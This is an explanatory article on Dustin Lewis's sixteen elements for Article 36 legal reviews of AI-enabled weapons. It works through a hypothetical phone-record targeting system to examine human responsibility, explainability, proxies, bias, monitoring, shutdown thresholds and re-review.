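# Dustin Lewis's sixteen elements for legal reviews of weapons that use artificial intelligence

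## What a weapons review must decide, and why Lewis wrote the list

In March 2019 Dustin A. Lewis, of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, published a list of sixteen things that a State's lawyers might assess when they review a weapon, or another tool or way of fighting, that involves artificial intelligence (AI). The list is the last part of his post *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence* on Humanitarian Law & Policy, a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under the blog's disclaimer, posts do not state ICRC policy, so the list is Lewis's own. The sixteen assessments, here called elements, range from whether a commander can still answer for an attack to whether engineers can foresee a software failure.

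The list is meant to help States carry out a legal duty that is much older than modern AI. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and one of its main treaties is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a State party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that State. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review.

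When States drafted the Protocol, some wanted an international body to judge new weapons. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the proposal got too little support, so each State was left to judge its own weapons. States mostly do this in secret, for reasons of national security.

### Who reviews, and in what order

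Article 36 does not name a reviewer. The ICRC's April 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, calls for at least a permanent procedure that is mandatory for all arms development or procurement. Some States have a committee drawn from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry. Others give the job to one department or to a service's senior military lawyer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) reads the duty more loosely, as one that an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could fulfil.

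But Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, because the commander may lack the technical knowledge and be unable to reach the engineers. Even the engineers may be unable to help, because a system might tell combatants from civilians very reliably in tests without anyone being able to explain why. Buchan remarks that such compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Training data can also be incomplete or biased, and an adversary can tamper with the software or disguise a school bus as a military transport.

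A State must review a weapon even while it is only studying it. This review can be light at first, but it becomes more thorough as development proceeds. A State that buys a weapon must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's conclusions. A material change to a system that has already passed requires a new review.

The treaty prescribes no method, but Buchan and the ICRC factsheet describe similar steps. The reviewer first establishes that Article 36 applies, then looks for a specific rule against this kind of weapon, such as the treaty bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. No treaty yet bans AI weapons as a class, so the review of most AI systems depends mainly on the next step, applying the general rules. These forbid weapons that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, that nobody can direct at a specific military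 objective, or that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage.

The general rules also include three that commanders usually apply on the spot. Distinction requires them to direct attacks at military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires them to do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm. A reviewer cannot settle in advance how these rules will apply to a particular strike, but can ask whether the system makes them harder to obey. The reviewer assesses the system's normal or expected use, not every imaginable misuse.

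The ICRC and Buchan disagree about what a reviewer should do when no existing rule covers a weapon. The ICRC says the reviewer should consider the Martens Clause, an old treaty formula that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan finds that State practice does not support the clause as a separate test, and would use it only to interpret other rules. The choice matters for AI because a separate test of humanity and conscience would weigh heavily against weapons that select human targets by themselves.

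The last step is to decide what conditions to attach. Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", many reviews should end in conditional approval. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a mounted machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer need not reject the vehicle, but should give commanders a checklist that limits its use to conditions in which it can comply with the law. If the reviewer has more serious doubts about an AI system, they might restrict it to defensive use or require direct human control throughout. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the State must not field the system.

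### Which AI systems count

Everything above assumes that the system falls under Article 36, which is often the hardest thing to establish with AI. The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Klonowska, then a researcher at the Asser Institute, writes on the ICRC blog that the drafters deliberately left the terms open so that States could not escape review by inventing new kinds of tools.

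Weapons are the easiest category to identify. Lawyers broadly agree that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human action once activated, clearly qualifies. Many States also review whole weapon systems, including the sensors and software integral to an attack. Buchan puts Israel's Iron Dome air defence in this group because identifying an incoming missile and intercepting it form one continuous process.

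A decision-support system breaks that chain by recommending or ranking options, such as targets, and leaving the decision to a person. Buchan's main examples are Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. His account of them rests largely on press reporting. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and Gospel does something similar for buildings and other structures. In both cases, human analysts vet the suggestions and senior intelligence officers make the final choice of target.

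Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel are both means of warfare. He takes his definition from Justin McClelland, a British officer who conducted weapons reviews. In 2003 McClelland described means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Lavender and Gospel help operators find people and structures to attack, so in Buchan's view they have that impact even though humans decide whether to strike. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The argument is a persuasive account of what such systems do, but it depends on how one interprets "direct", a word that comes from McClelland's journal article and not from the treaty.

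Other writers reach a similar result with different tests. Netta Goussac's companion post for the ICRC (2019) would include a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system or of how forces use one. Klonowska's book chapter *Article 36* (2022) proposes four criteria, all of which an item must meet: it poses a challenge to the application of IHL, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. Her blog post contrasts a camera feed, which only displays information, with target-recognition software, which interprets it before a person sees it.

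According to Buchan, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", not means and methods more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, defines a weapon system as only the weapon and those components that directly cause injury or damage. A stand-alone target recommender would seem to fall outside that definition, but a party to the Protocol that accepted Buchan's reading would have to review it.

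Another Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people marked as targets to their homes, where civilians are likely to be. Buchan thinks reviewers would have to warn commanders of the risk of excessive harm, require a careful estimate of it before each strike, and press commanders to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present. But if the system is not a means of warfare, Article 36 does not require anyone to write that warning.

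### How many States carry out reviews

Over 170 States are parties to the Protocol. Buchan wrote in 2026 that fewer than 20 States are known to conduct reviews, but he took that figure from Patrick Griffiths's article in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). Goussac gave the same figure, also in 2019, and noted that more than 100 States had developed or acquired weapons the year before.

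Jevglevskaja gives a somewhat newer count in *International Law and Weapons Review*, a book that cites work from as late as 2021. She finds at least twenty States that have review processes or have officially confirmed having them. She starts from nine that the ICRC listed in 2006, among them Australia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. She adds four whose reviewing authorities she interviewed and seven that declared their practice in international meetings, including Russia and Israel. The rise from nine to twenty is therefore partly due to better information, and a State's declaration that it complies with Article 36 reveals little about how thorough its reviews are. Governments have since become somewhat more open. At a meeting in Geneva in March 2025, which *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises, government experts presented their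 national practices to one another. Still, most parties to the Protocol have no known procedure.

Buchan knows of only two non-parties that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds States whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means, but does not go as far as accepting a customary duty to conduct them.

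Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions is another possible basis for the duty. It obliges States to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICRC infers from this a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees in part, but holds that this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it requires a review only against IHL, and only before a weapon enters service rather than from the first study. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that it is wider in two respects. Common Article 1 does not mention weapons, means or methods, so it could cover AI systems that are none of these, and it continues to apply after a system is in the field.

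### The workshop and the argument of the post

Lewis's post grew out of a workshop on AI and the international law of armed conflict, held at Harvard Law School in December 2018. His Harvard programme sponsored it with the ICRC's delegation for the United States and Canada and the Stockton Center for International Law at the US Naval War College. One session dealt with legal reviews. Lewis came away convinced that States needed robust testing, verification and monitoring, partly to comply with the law. He also thought that careful reviews might help build trust, which seemed to be lacking among at least some technologically advanced States.

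Lewis defines AI broadly. Because no definition is generally accepted, he starts from AI as a science, drawing on the computer scientist Barbara J. Grosz. Researchers work out how intelligent behaviour might proceed and how to represent it, then build models, data, algorithms and systems that embody that understanding. The definition covers programs that follow explicit logical rules, reason with probabilities, or learn statistical patterns from data, so a reviewer cannot dismiss the list just because a system does not use machine learning.

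Lewis cites the rapporteur of the committee that drafted Article 36, who thought that a State's finding that a weapon is lawful or unlawful is not binding internationally. If that is right, a favourable review does not protect a State against another State that reads the law differently. States are still expected not to develop or adopt a weapon without at least carefully examining its legality.

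Reviewers must apply what Lewis calls primary norms, which are rules on what conduct is lawful, as distinct from rules on who is responsible for a breach. States agree on many of these norms, but not on enough to give all reviewers a single standard. Lewis gives three examples.

One is direct participation in hostilities. States agree that civilians lose their immunity from direct attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. But the US Department of Defense says in its *Law of War Manual* that the Protocol's wording of this rule does not match customary law in every detail. Two States reviewing the same target-recognition software might therefore test it against different rules on whom a force may attack.

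Lewis also reports that some States, apparently including the United Kingdom, were considering whether reviews must take human rights law into account. The answer could change a review's outcome, because IHL traditionally permits much more death and destruction than human rights law does. Article 36 refers to "any other rule of international law", which favours including human rights law, and Buchan and the ICRC, in its factsheet, both read it that way. Buchan concedes that the relationship between the two bodies of law remains contested. For instance, it is unsettled how far the right to privacy protects people in a city when an AI system conducts mass surveillance there during a war.

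States still disagree about whether autonomous weapons need a new norm of their own. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of such weapons. Other States replied that existing IHL was sufficient. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written ahead of a treaty review conference in November 2026, the ICRC was still pressing States to open negotiations.

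Lewis leaves these disputes open. He holds that States must review their weapons anyway, and that a list of things to examine may help the reviewers. He lists the elements in no order of importance, and some of them overlap. He stresses that the list is not exhaustive. By including an element, he takes no position on whether international law already requires States to consider it.

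## Elements 1 to 8: checking that people remain responsible and legal protections hold

In his post on the ICRC blog, Lewis defines only two of the first eight elements, reconstructability and normative inversion. He does not say what evidence a reviewer should ask for or what would count as a failure. Anyone who applies the list must therefore interpret it, with some help from his later writing.

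Five of the eight elements concern the "preservation" of something, such as attributability or human knowledge. This suggests that Lewis thinks these qualities already exist in ordinary military practice and wants to know whether AI removes them. He also applies the elements to "an employment" of a system, meaning a use of it, so a reviewer would have to examine the staff procedures around a program as well as its code.

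To illustrate the elements, suppose that a State is reviewing a decision-support system that searches phone and movement records for suspected fighters. For simplicity, a "fighter" is anyone whom the law allows the State's forces to attack, and everyone else is a civilian. The system covers a district of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It detects 90% of the fighters, so it flags 90 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. Of the 585 people flagged, only 90 (15.4%) are fighters. Most are civilians, even though the system flags only 5% of civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters in the district by 99 to 1.

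### Legal agency and attributability

The first element is whether a use of the system preserves the "legal agency of humans". Lewis (2022) discusses what this might mean in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, where he argues that existing international law presupposes that only humans exercise and implement it on a State's behalf, and that a State may not hand over any part of that role to an artificial agent. He hedges the claim with "arguably", but it has some official support. The US *Law of War Manual*, which he cites, says that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war".

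Lewis expects people to do more than click "approve" at the end of the process. They should understand how the tool will perform in the circumstances, work out which law applies, judge beforehand whether the use would be lawful, and impose any limits that the law requires. A reviewer could check for this in trials by finding out who may reject a flag, how long they have to decide, and how often they reject one. If analysts approved 500 of the 585 flags, at least 410 of the people they approved would be civilians, and the reviewer would have good reason to think that the analysts were merely endorsing the software's output. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on States to prevent life-and-death decisions from being "de facto automated" in this way, and to keep systems within the cognitive capacities of their users.

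Under the second element, attributability, Lewis wants the weapon's use to remain attributable "at least to a State and to an individual", including a commander where relevant. State and individual responsibility are separate questions, since a State can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual has committed a crime. Both questions become harder when several States choose targets together, an example Lewis (2020) uses in developing the idea.

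For the phone system, a reviewer could ask for a record of who supplied the data, who set the score at which the system flags a person, and who approves each target. The system would fail this check if everyone could hold someone else responsible. For example, an analyst might say she relied on the software, and her commander might say he relied on her, while the contractor who set the score never knew what the flags were for.

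### Explainability and reconstructability

Lewis says least about the third element, naming the preservation of explainability without elaborating. A system is usually considered explainable if people can say why it produced a particular output. For instance, an analyst might learn that the phone system flagged a man because he changed SIM cards often and visited a certain building at night. If the analyst sees only a name and a score, the system fails this element. A reviewer should also check that the explanations are true, perhaps by altering the records and seeing whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Lewis does not say whether an engineer, a commander or a judge needs the explanation.

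Reconstructability means that people must be able to work out what went into the "computational components", how they worked, what they relied on, what they produced and who adopted them. Lewis uses this term for the models, data, code and related parts. The reconstruction must be possible both during and after use, and it must cover all potential legal consequences. As a "possible guidepost", he suggests that the use should be "capable of being subject to juridical scrutiny, including by a judicial organ", such as a court.

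A system can have one of these qualities without the other. The logs might show that a particular version of the model gave a man a score of 0.93 on Tuesday morning and that a named analyst approved him as a target six minutes later. An investigator could then reconstruct the decision even if nobody could explain the score. A system might also display good reasons for a score on the screen without anyone saving them.

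Evidence that decisions can be reconstructed would include saved copies of each version of the model and its data, the settings in use at the time, and a record of what each person saw and decided. A reviewer could test this by asking someone who took no part in a trial run to retrace one decision from its records. The system would fail this element if retraining overwrote the earlier model, or if a contractor held the logs and could refuse to release them.

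Kwik and Van Engers, two legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, link this kind of record to duties that States already have. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, they point out that a State must take effective measures against violations, which includes finding out what went wrong and preventing it from happening again. This is difficult with an opaque model, and harder still if the weapon destroys itself on impact. If several systems use the same algorithm, the State must correct the fault in all of them.

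Military secrecy is a further obstacle. Lewis warns of a "double black box", where official secrecy surrounds a technology that is already hard to understand. However, his guidepost does not require publication, and it can reasonably be read as allowing classified logs as long as a court could obtain them.

### Proxies

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. In the fifth element, Lewis asks whether the computational components "may or may not be permitted" to serve as proxies for "any legally relevant characteristics", which leaves open whether a proxy is ever acceptable. Lewis later gives direct participation in hostilities as an example of such a characteristic, and observes that outsiders can rarely tell how armed forces construct their proxies for it.

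The phone system measures how closely a person's calls and movements match those of people whom the State has already labelled as fighters. It uses this resemblance as a proxy for the legal question of whether the person is a fighter. A taxi driver, a paramedic or a fighter's brother could all score highly. The legal category is also hard to define. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, quotes a US naval handbook which says that international law has no definition of direct participation, and which tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available.

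A reviewer would need a written statement of what each input is supposed to indicate, and separate error rates for fighters and civilians from tests on people like those in the district. A single accuracy figure would be misleading. The phone system classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 residents correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

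A person flagged by the proxy is still about 15 times as likely to be a fighter as a resident chosen at random, which may justify a closer look but does not establish that person's legal status. A real reviewer would know less than the example assumes, because nobody has a reliable count of the fighters in a district, and the State's earlier labels may be wrong or biased.

### Human intent and human knowledge

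The sixth element is whether a use preserves the human intent and knowledge that bear on the responsibility of States and individuals, including criminal responsibility. Kwik and Van Engers show why opaque software could undermine both. They read the statute of the International Criminal Court as requiring that a defendant knew the violation would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Some legal standards require only that the person knew of a risk and accepted it, but even those will not be met if the user has no idea how the system works.

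They illustrate the problem with *US v. Coscia*, a 2017 case about a trader whose software manipulated the market by placing false orders. The court found sufficient intent, relying heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for programs that would do this. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had discovered this tactic by itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove.

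For the phone system, the most useful evidence may be the briefing that commanders receive. A commander who learns that 495 of the 585 flags are wrong, and still orders attacks on everyone listed, knows that most of the people attacked will probably be civilians. If the commander is told only that the system is "95% accurate", they can plausibly claim to have believed that most would not be civilians. That briefing would fail the element, because it gives the commander a good excuse and leaves the civilians unprotected. Kwik and Van Engers warn that high opacity could "shield users and designers by maintaining their ignorance" in this way.

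### Normative inversion

As an example of the seventh element, Lewis says that a reviewer should make sure the components do not operate on the assumption that "every person may prima facie be directly attacked", because this would invert the general presumption that people are civilians. Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, which contains that presumption, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that developers who act in good faith will therefore set their systems cautiously, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer false alarms.

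Few developers are likely to program the opposite assumption openly. It could more easily enter through staff procedure, for example if staff treat a flag as sufficient grounds for attack unless an analyst finds a reason to remove the name. Each of the 495 civilians on the list would then be treated as a target until someone found evidence in their favour, although the law requires evidence against them first. Lewis mentions only the computational components, so calling this normative inversion extends his words, but the effect is the same. The Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends, but the odds are 5.5 to 1 that any given person on this list is a civilian, so the flag alone plainly leaves doubt.

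A simple check is to find out what happens when nobody acts on a flag. The system and its procedures preserve the presumption if the flagged name comes off the target list until someone confirms it with other evidence, but invert it if the name stays on.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives another reason why a flag cannot be enough. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuation, which means establishing exactly which person or object is the target. He writes about autonomous weapons, but the duty applies to any attack and must be met for the particular person attacked. A flag from the phone system contributes some information, and the test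 results help to show how reliable it is. Neither establishes the person's legal status or shows that whoever is carrying the phone tonight is the person whose movements produced the score.

### Value decisions and normative judgments

The eighth element, the most strictly worded of the group, is that IHL-related value decisions and normative judgments are reserved "only to humans". Proportionality is the clearest case, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing military advantage. A system would fail this element if a program labelled a planned strike "proportionate" and staff simply adopted the label.

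Value decisions can also be hidden in a program's settings. Whoever tuned the phone system to catch 90% of fighters while flagging 5% of civilians decided, in effect, that 495 wrong flags were acceptable in exchange for 90 correct ones. A human made that decision, but it may have been an engineer working two years earlier in another country. Lewis does not specify in this sentence which humans must decide, or when. He later includes engineers among the people who may act for a State, but he also expects someone to assess each anticipated use in its particular circumstances, so an engineer's setting would not be enough on its own. A reviewer could ask for a list of all such settings and the name of the officer who approved each one.

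Autonomous weapons pose a harder problem. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine, and suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari argues that the operator cannot do this when the weapon itself finds the individual target, because the duty to verify continues until that target has been identified. If he is right, a machine will do part of the verification in any such attack. Whether that violates the eighth element probably depends on how much legal judgment it takes to identify the target. Matching a vehicle to the stored profile of a tank takes little, but deciding whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities takes a great deal.

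### The dispute over explainability

Writers disagree about how much explanation the law requires. Human Rights Watch would require explainability in all military AI systems. Kwik and Van Engers take a more moderate position, based on the role of foresight in IHL. A commander must estimate the expected harm before attacking, so Kwik and Van Engers consider a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Testing cannot fully rule out such behaviour, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Engineers who can see how a model reaches its results can tell whether it has learned the task correctly.

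They concede that no rule of IHL explicitly bans opaque AI, that the law does not require perfect accuracy, and that a commander needs only a reasonable working understanding of the system. Still, they think there is a case that a State could not use a fully opaque weapon while meeting all its obligations. Their article deals mainly with robotic weapons and sets aside purely digital decision-support tools, but Sullivan makes a similar argument about software that recommends targets. He doubts that a commander can verify a target without knowing what information led the system to select it and how the system weighed that information. He also regrets that governments seem to be losing interest in explainability. NATO's first AI strategy made it a core principle, but the revised strategy sets no goals for it.

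The best reply to Sullivan's argument is that the commander has to verify the target but need not verify the software. If a drone films a flagged man firing a rocket, the commander has good evidence that he is a fighter, whatever caused the system to flag him. Sullivan's argument is therefore strongest when the flag itself is part of the reason for attacking.

Wood is more sceptical about the value of explanations in the field. He thinks users mainly need to predict when a system will work, which they can learn by training with it. The handler of a military dog cannot read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Militaries have used missiles that home in on radar signals for decades without needing them to provide explanations.

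Wood also thinks that explanations can do harm. In combat, a short explanation will probably leave out factors that matter, while a full one will take too long to read. Some explanations are also misleading. Wood describes an image-recognition system that produced heatmaps showing which parts of a dog photograph it had relied on. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". He fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a "check box" and neglect the close teamwork between people and machines that prevents accidents. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge the humanitarian argument that an opaque model might save more lives than an explainable one that performs worse.

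Wood's points are serious, but his strongest examples involve radars and aircraft. He says that opacity matters less in combat between fighter jets because targeting mistakes are less likely there. The phone system has to find a few fighters among thousands of civilians. In the example, the State knows its error rates exactly but still can't tell from them which 90 of the 585 people are fighters. An explanation might help. If it showed that the system flagged a woman because she calls a fighter's number every evening, an analyst could find out whether he is her son. Good test results can also go out of date, since fighters may change how they use their phones.

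The two sides agree on much of what matters to a reviewer. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to designers and to people who investigate faults, and Kwik and Van Engers want developers to build in interpretability from the start, when a review can still influence the design. They disagree about how much explanation users need in the field, which should depend on how far users rely on the output. A reviewer could reasonably approve the phone system without explanations for analysts if staff used it only to decide whom to investigate and had to have independent evidence before any attack. If a flag were to count as evidence against a person, the analysts would need to know why the system had produced it.

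## Elements 9 to 16: checking the software and its operation in the field

A reviewer who approves the hypothetical phone system relies on tests from one district at one time. Lewis's last eight elements mostly concern problems that could arise later, when the software fails or conditions no longer match the test data. On these elements, the reviewer needs answers from the engineers more often than from the commanders.

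In his post on the ICRC blog, Lewis asks reviewers only to assess the "feasibility or not" of three safeguards: monitoring, shutdown thresholds and predictive maintenance. A reviewer could therefore complete the ninth element by finding that nobody could monitor the system. But without monitoring there is less reason to believe that the system will keep performing as it did in tests, so the reviewer should narrow the approved uses or withhold approval.

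### Monitoring and thresholds

The ninth element concerns "ongoing monitoring of the operation of the computational components". Suppose the State moves the phone system to a new district, which also has 10,000 residents and 100 fighters. The unchanged software still finds 90 of the fighters, but it now wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 civilians instead of 5%. That is 990 people, so the list grows to 1,080 names, of which only 90 (8.3%) belong to fighters. The list now has 11 civilians for every fighter, up from 5.5.

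The reviewer should ask the engineers what they could measure in the field that would reveal this. The easiest thing to measure is the number of flags, which has risen from 585 to 1,080. But staff can't tell from the count alone whether the system is failing or the district has more fighters, because they don't know how many fighters there are. If the system still wrongly flagged only 5% of civilians, a district with about 682 fighters would produce the same 1,080 flags, and about 57% of the people on the list would be fighters.

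To find out, they would have to check a random sample of flags against evidence that does not come from phone records. Out of 100 flags, they should expect to confirm about 8 fighters if the system is failing and about 57 if the district has many fighters. A system that works as it did in the original tests would yield about 15, which is harder to distinguish from the result of a failing system.

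Even this assumes that the checkers can establish the truth, which is often impossible in war. They cannot safely visit 100 homes in territory that the enemy controls. If a strike kills a flagged man, nobody can ask him why he kept changing SIM cards, and the unit that killed him has a motive to record him as a fighter. The ten fighters the system missed do not appear in its output. Staff could also track how often analysts reject flags, but analysts who trust the software too much will reject few even if it becomes less accurate. A reviewer could therefore make approval conditional on a weekly audit by people outside the targeting staff, who would report unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as successes.

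The tenth element covers "deactivation thresholds and/or additional review thresholds". If the State sets these in advance, nobody has to argue for a shutdown in the middle of an offensive. The engineers must first say how much the figures vary when the system is working properly, because a threshold that is too tight would stop it constantly.

For example, the reviewer might require staff to stop using the list if the number of flags rises more than 25% above the original 585, and to audit 100 flags before resuming. If the audit confirms ten or fewer fighters, the system stays off until lawyers have reviewed it again. In the new district, the 1,080 flags would trigger the pause on the first run. If the auditors classify everyone correctly, the audit would then keep the system off about four times in five. A system performing as it did in the original tests would fail the same audit less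 than one time in ten. A stricter threshold would catch more failures but cause more false alarms, so setting it is another value decision of the kind that Lewis's eighth element reserves to humans.

### Safety features and improvisation

Lewis words the eleventh element more firmly. It concerns "the prevention of the continued employment" of a system after a critical safety feature has degraded. The engineers need to identify the features the approval depends on and explain how anyone would notice if one stopped working. In the phone system, one such feature might be a register of medics and aid workers, whose numbers the program removes from the list. If the program loses its connection to the register, it might issue an unfiltered list. The reviewer could require the program to issue no names until the connection returns.

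People can also be a safety feature. Suppose the analysts had half an hour to examine each of the original 585 flags. With 1,080 flags and the same staff and hours, they have about 16 minutes per flag, so the software's decline has also weakened the analysts' check on its errors. A cap on the number of flags per analyst would prevent this, provided that names stay off the target list until an analyst has examined them.

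The twelfth element calls for limits, and where warranted prohibitions, on "possible forms of 'improvisation'". Lewis puts the word in quotation marks but does not define it. It could mean software finding its own way to do a task, or soldiers finding new uses for the software. A reviewer should therefore ask what the program can change without a person's approval and what its users can change without the reviewer's approval. An analyst under pressure to find targets might lower the score needed for a flag. A unit might connect the list to armed drones, which would turn a decision-support system into part of an autonomous weapon. The reviewer could have the engineers lock the required score and could prohibit any direct connection to a weapon.

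### Representations and biases

Lewis's thirteenth element covers "representations", by which he means "the configurations of the models and their features". These determine how a program models the world. The phone system treats each phone as one person, and its engineers should be able to say where that assumption fails. A family of six sharing a phone would look like one person with erratic habits, and someone without a phone would not appear at all. A sensible condition would forbid staff from using the phone data to estimate how many civilians are near a target, because a crowded building with few phones could look almost empty.

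The fourteenth element covers "the biases capable of arising in relation to the computational components". Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study these biases in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025). They define bias as a systemic, unfair and unintended inclination towards or against certain people. Their evidence comes from existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It therefore helps a reviewer know what to look for, but does not measure how often bias occurs in systems that armed forces use.

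Bruun and Bo trace bias to three sources. The first is society, whose inequalities are reflected in training data. For instance, if the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a system may be more likely to identify black people as threats. The second is developers, who add their own biases when they label data or choose proxies. The third is the system's use, which can introduce bias if the war changes how people live, so that the training data no longer match reality, or if the software adapts to its users' preferences. A reviewer might therefore forbid the phone system to learn from analysts' approvals, since it could reproduce their prejudices.

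One of their examples closely fits the phone system. Developers might treat prepaid phones as a sign of a fighter, although civilians in some communities commonly use them. Suppose this explains the errors in the new district. One-fifth of its civilians, or 1,980 people, have prepaid phones, and the system wrongly flags 30% of them, or 594. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 7,920, or 396, which brings the total to 990. The system works as well as before for most civilians, but those with prepaid phones are six times as likely as other civilians to be wrongly flagged. The overall rate of 10% doesn't show this difference, so the reviewer should ask for separate error rates for different groups. The approval could exclude districts where prepaid phones are much more common than in the test data.

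The legal consequences depend on the kind of error. If a biased system mistakes civilians for fighters, the State may breach the rule of distinction and the duty to verify targets. If it overlooks civilians near a target, the commander will underestimate the expected harm and may order a disproportionate attack. Bruun and Bo note that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. A program that relies on pre-war data could therefore undercount these people, who would find it hardest to flee.

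Whether such an error violates distinction or proportionality depends largely on whether someone should have foreseen the bias. The duty to take precautions is easier to breach, because a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough. This helps explain why Bruun and Bo single out precautions in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025). Once engineers have told a reviewer about the prepaid phones, the State can hardly claim it could not have foreseen the wrong flags.

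IHL also prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but according to SIPRI it is unclear whether it applies to targeting.

Developers cannot remove bias completely, and attempts to reduce it have drawbacks. For example, more representative data may require more surveillance of the local population. Most of the experts Bruun and Bo consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas. Most would also limit these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, because a system that has to interpret human behaviour is especially vulnerable to bias.

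### Dependencies and predictive maintenance

The fifteenth element covers "dependencies within and between the computational components" and the relationships among them. Engineers should be able to say what the system relies on and how changing one part would affect the rest. The phone system might use one model to estimate where a phone is and another to compare its movements with those of known fighters. If the phone company changes how it records locations, both models could give wrong results without any error message.

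A dependency can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose staff may put a flagged person on the target list only if a second source confirms the flag. If that source is another program that uses the same phone records, it may repeat the original mistake and appear to confirm the flag. The reviewer should require the confirmation to come from different data.

Goussac and Liivoja point out in their Lieber Institute post that companies may hold much of the performance data a reviewer needs, and that contracts and proprietary interests can hinder sharing. They compare buying some AI systems to buying a service, because the supplier has to keep changing the product. The reviewer could approve a system only if the contract gives the State access to test data and prevents the supplier from installing updates without the State's consent.

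The sixteenth element, predictive maintenance, means "anticipating, forewarning and preventing failures, degradation, or damage" before repairs become necessary. Monitoring might show that the wrong-flag rate has doubled, whereas predictive maintenance would aim to act before it did. The reviewer should ask what is likely to fail first and what signs would precede the failure. A hardware sensor might overheat, for example, while the most likely failure in the phone system is that its training data go out of date. If tests suggest that the model stays reliable for about three months, the approval could expire after two unless engineers have retested the model on recent data.

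### When a changed system needs a new review

Under the conditions above, lawyers would have to review the phone system again after its move. It is less clear whether Article 36 itself requires a new review, because the duty applies to "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan holds that an existing system becomes new only after a material change. For example, a State must repeat the review if it modifies a program that defends its own networks so that it can pursue attackers on theirs, but not if it makes a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. He concludes that States do not have to review AI systems continuously throughout their life cycle.

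He contrasts his view with Australia's 2024 guide, which extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception to their "in-service use". Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, explains the approach in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Lawyers first tell the designers about the State's legal obligations, then determine before use whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitor whether it remains lawful during the conflict.

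The two positions are closer than they appear. Buchan describes what Article 36 requires, while Copeland presents the wider process as something States may adopt. An earlier instruction from the Australian Department of Defence required a review of any "new or materially modified" weapon before it entered service, which is very close to Buchan's test. Monitoring a weapon's legality can also mean watching for changes that would require a new review, rather than repeating the whole review. Buchan's test depends on someone watching for those changes.

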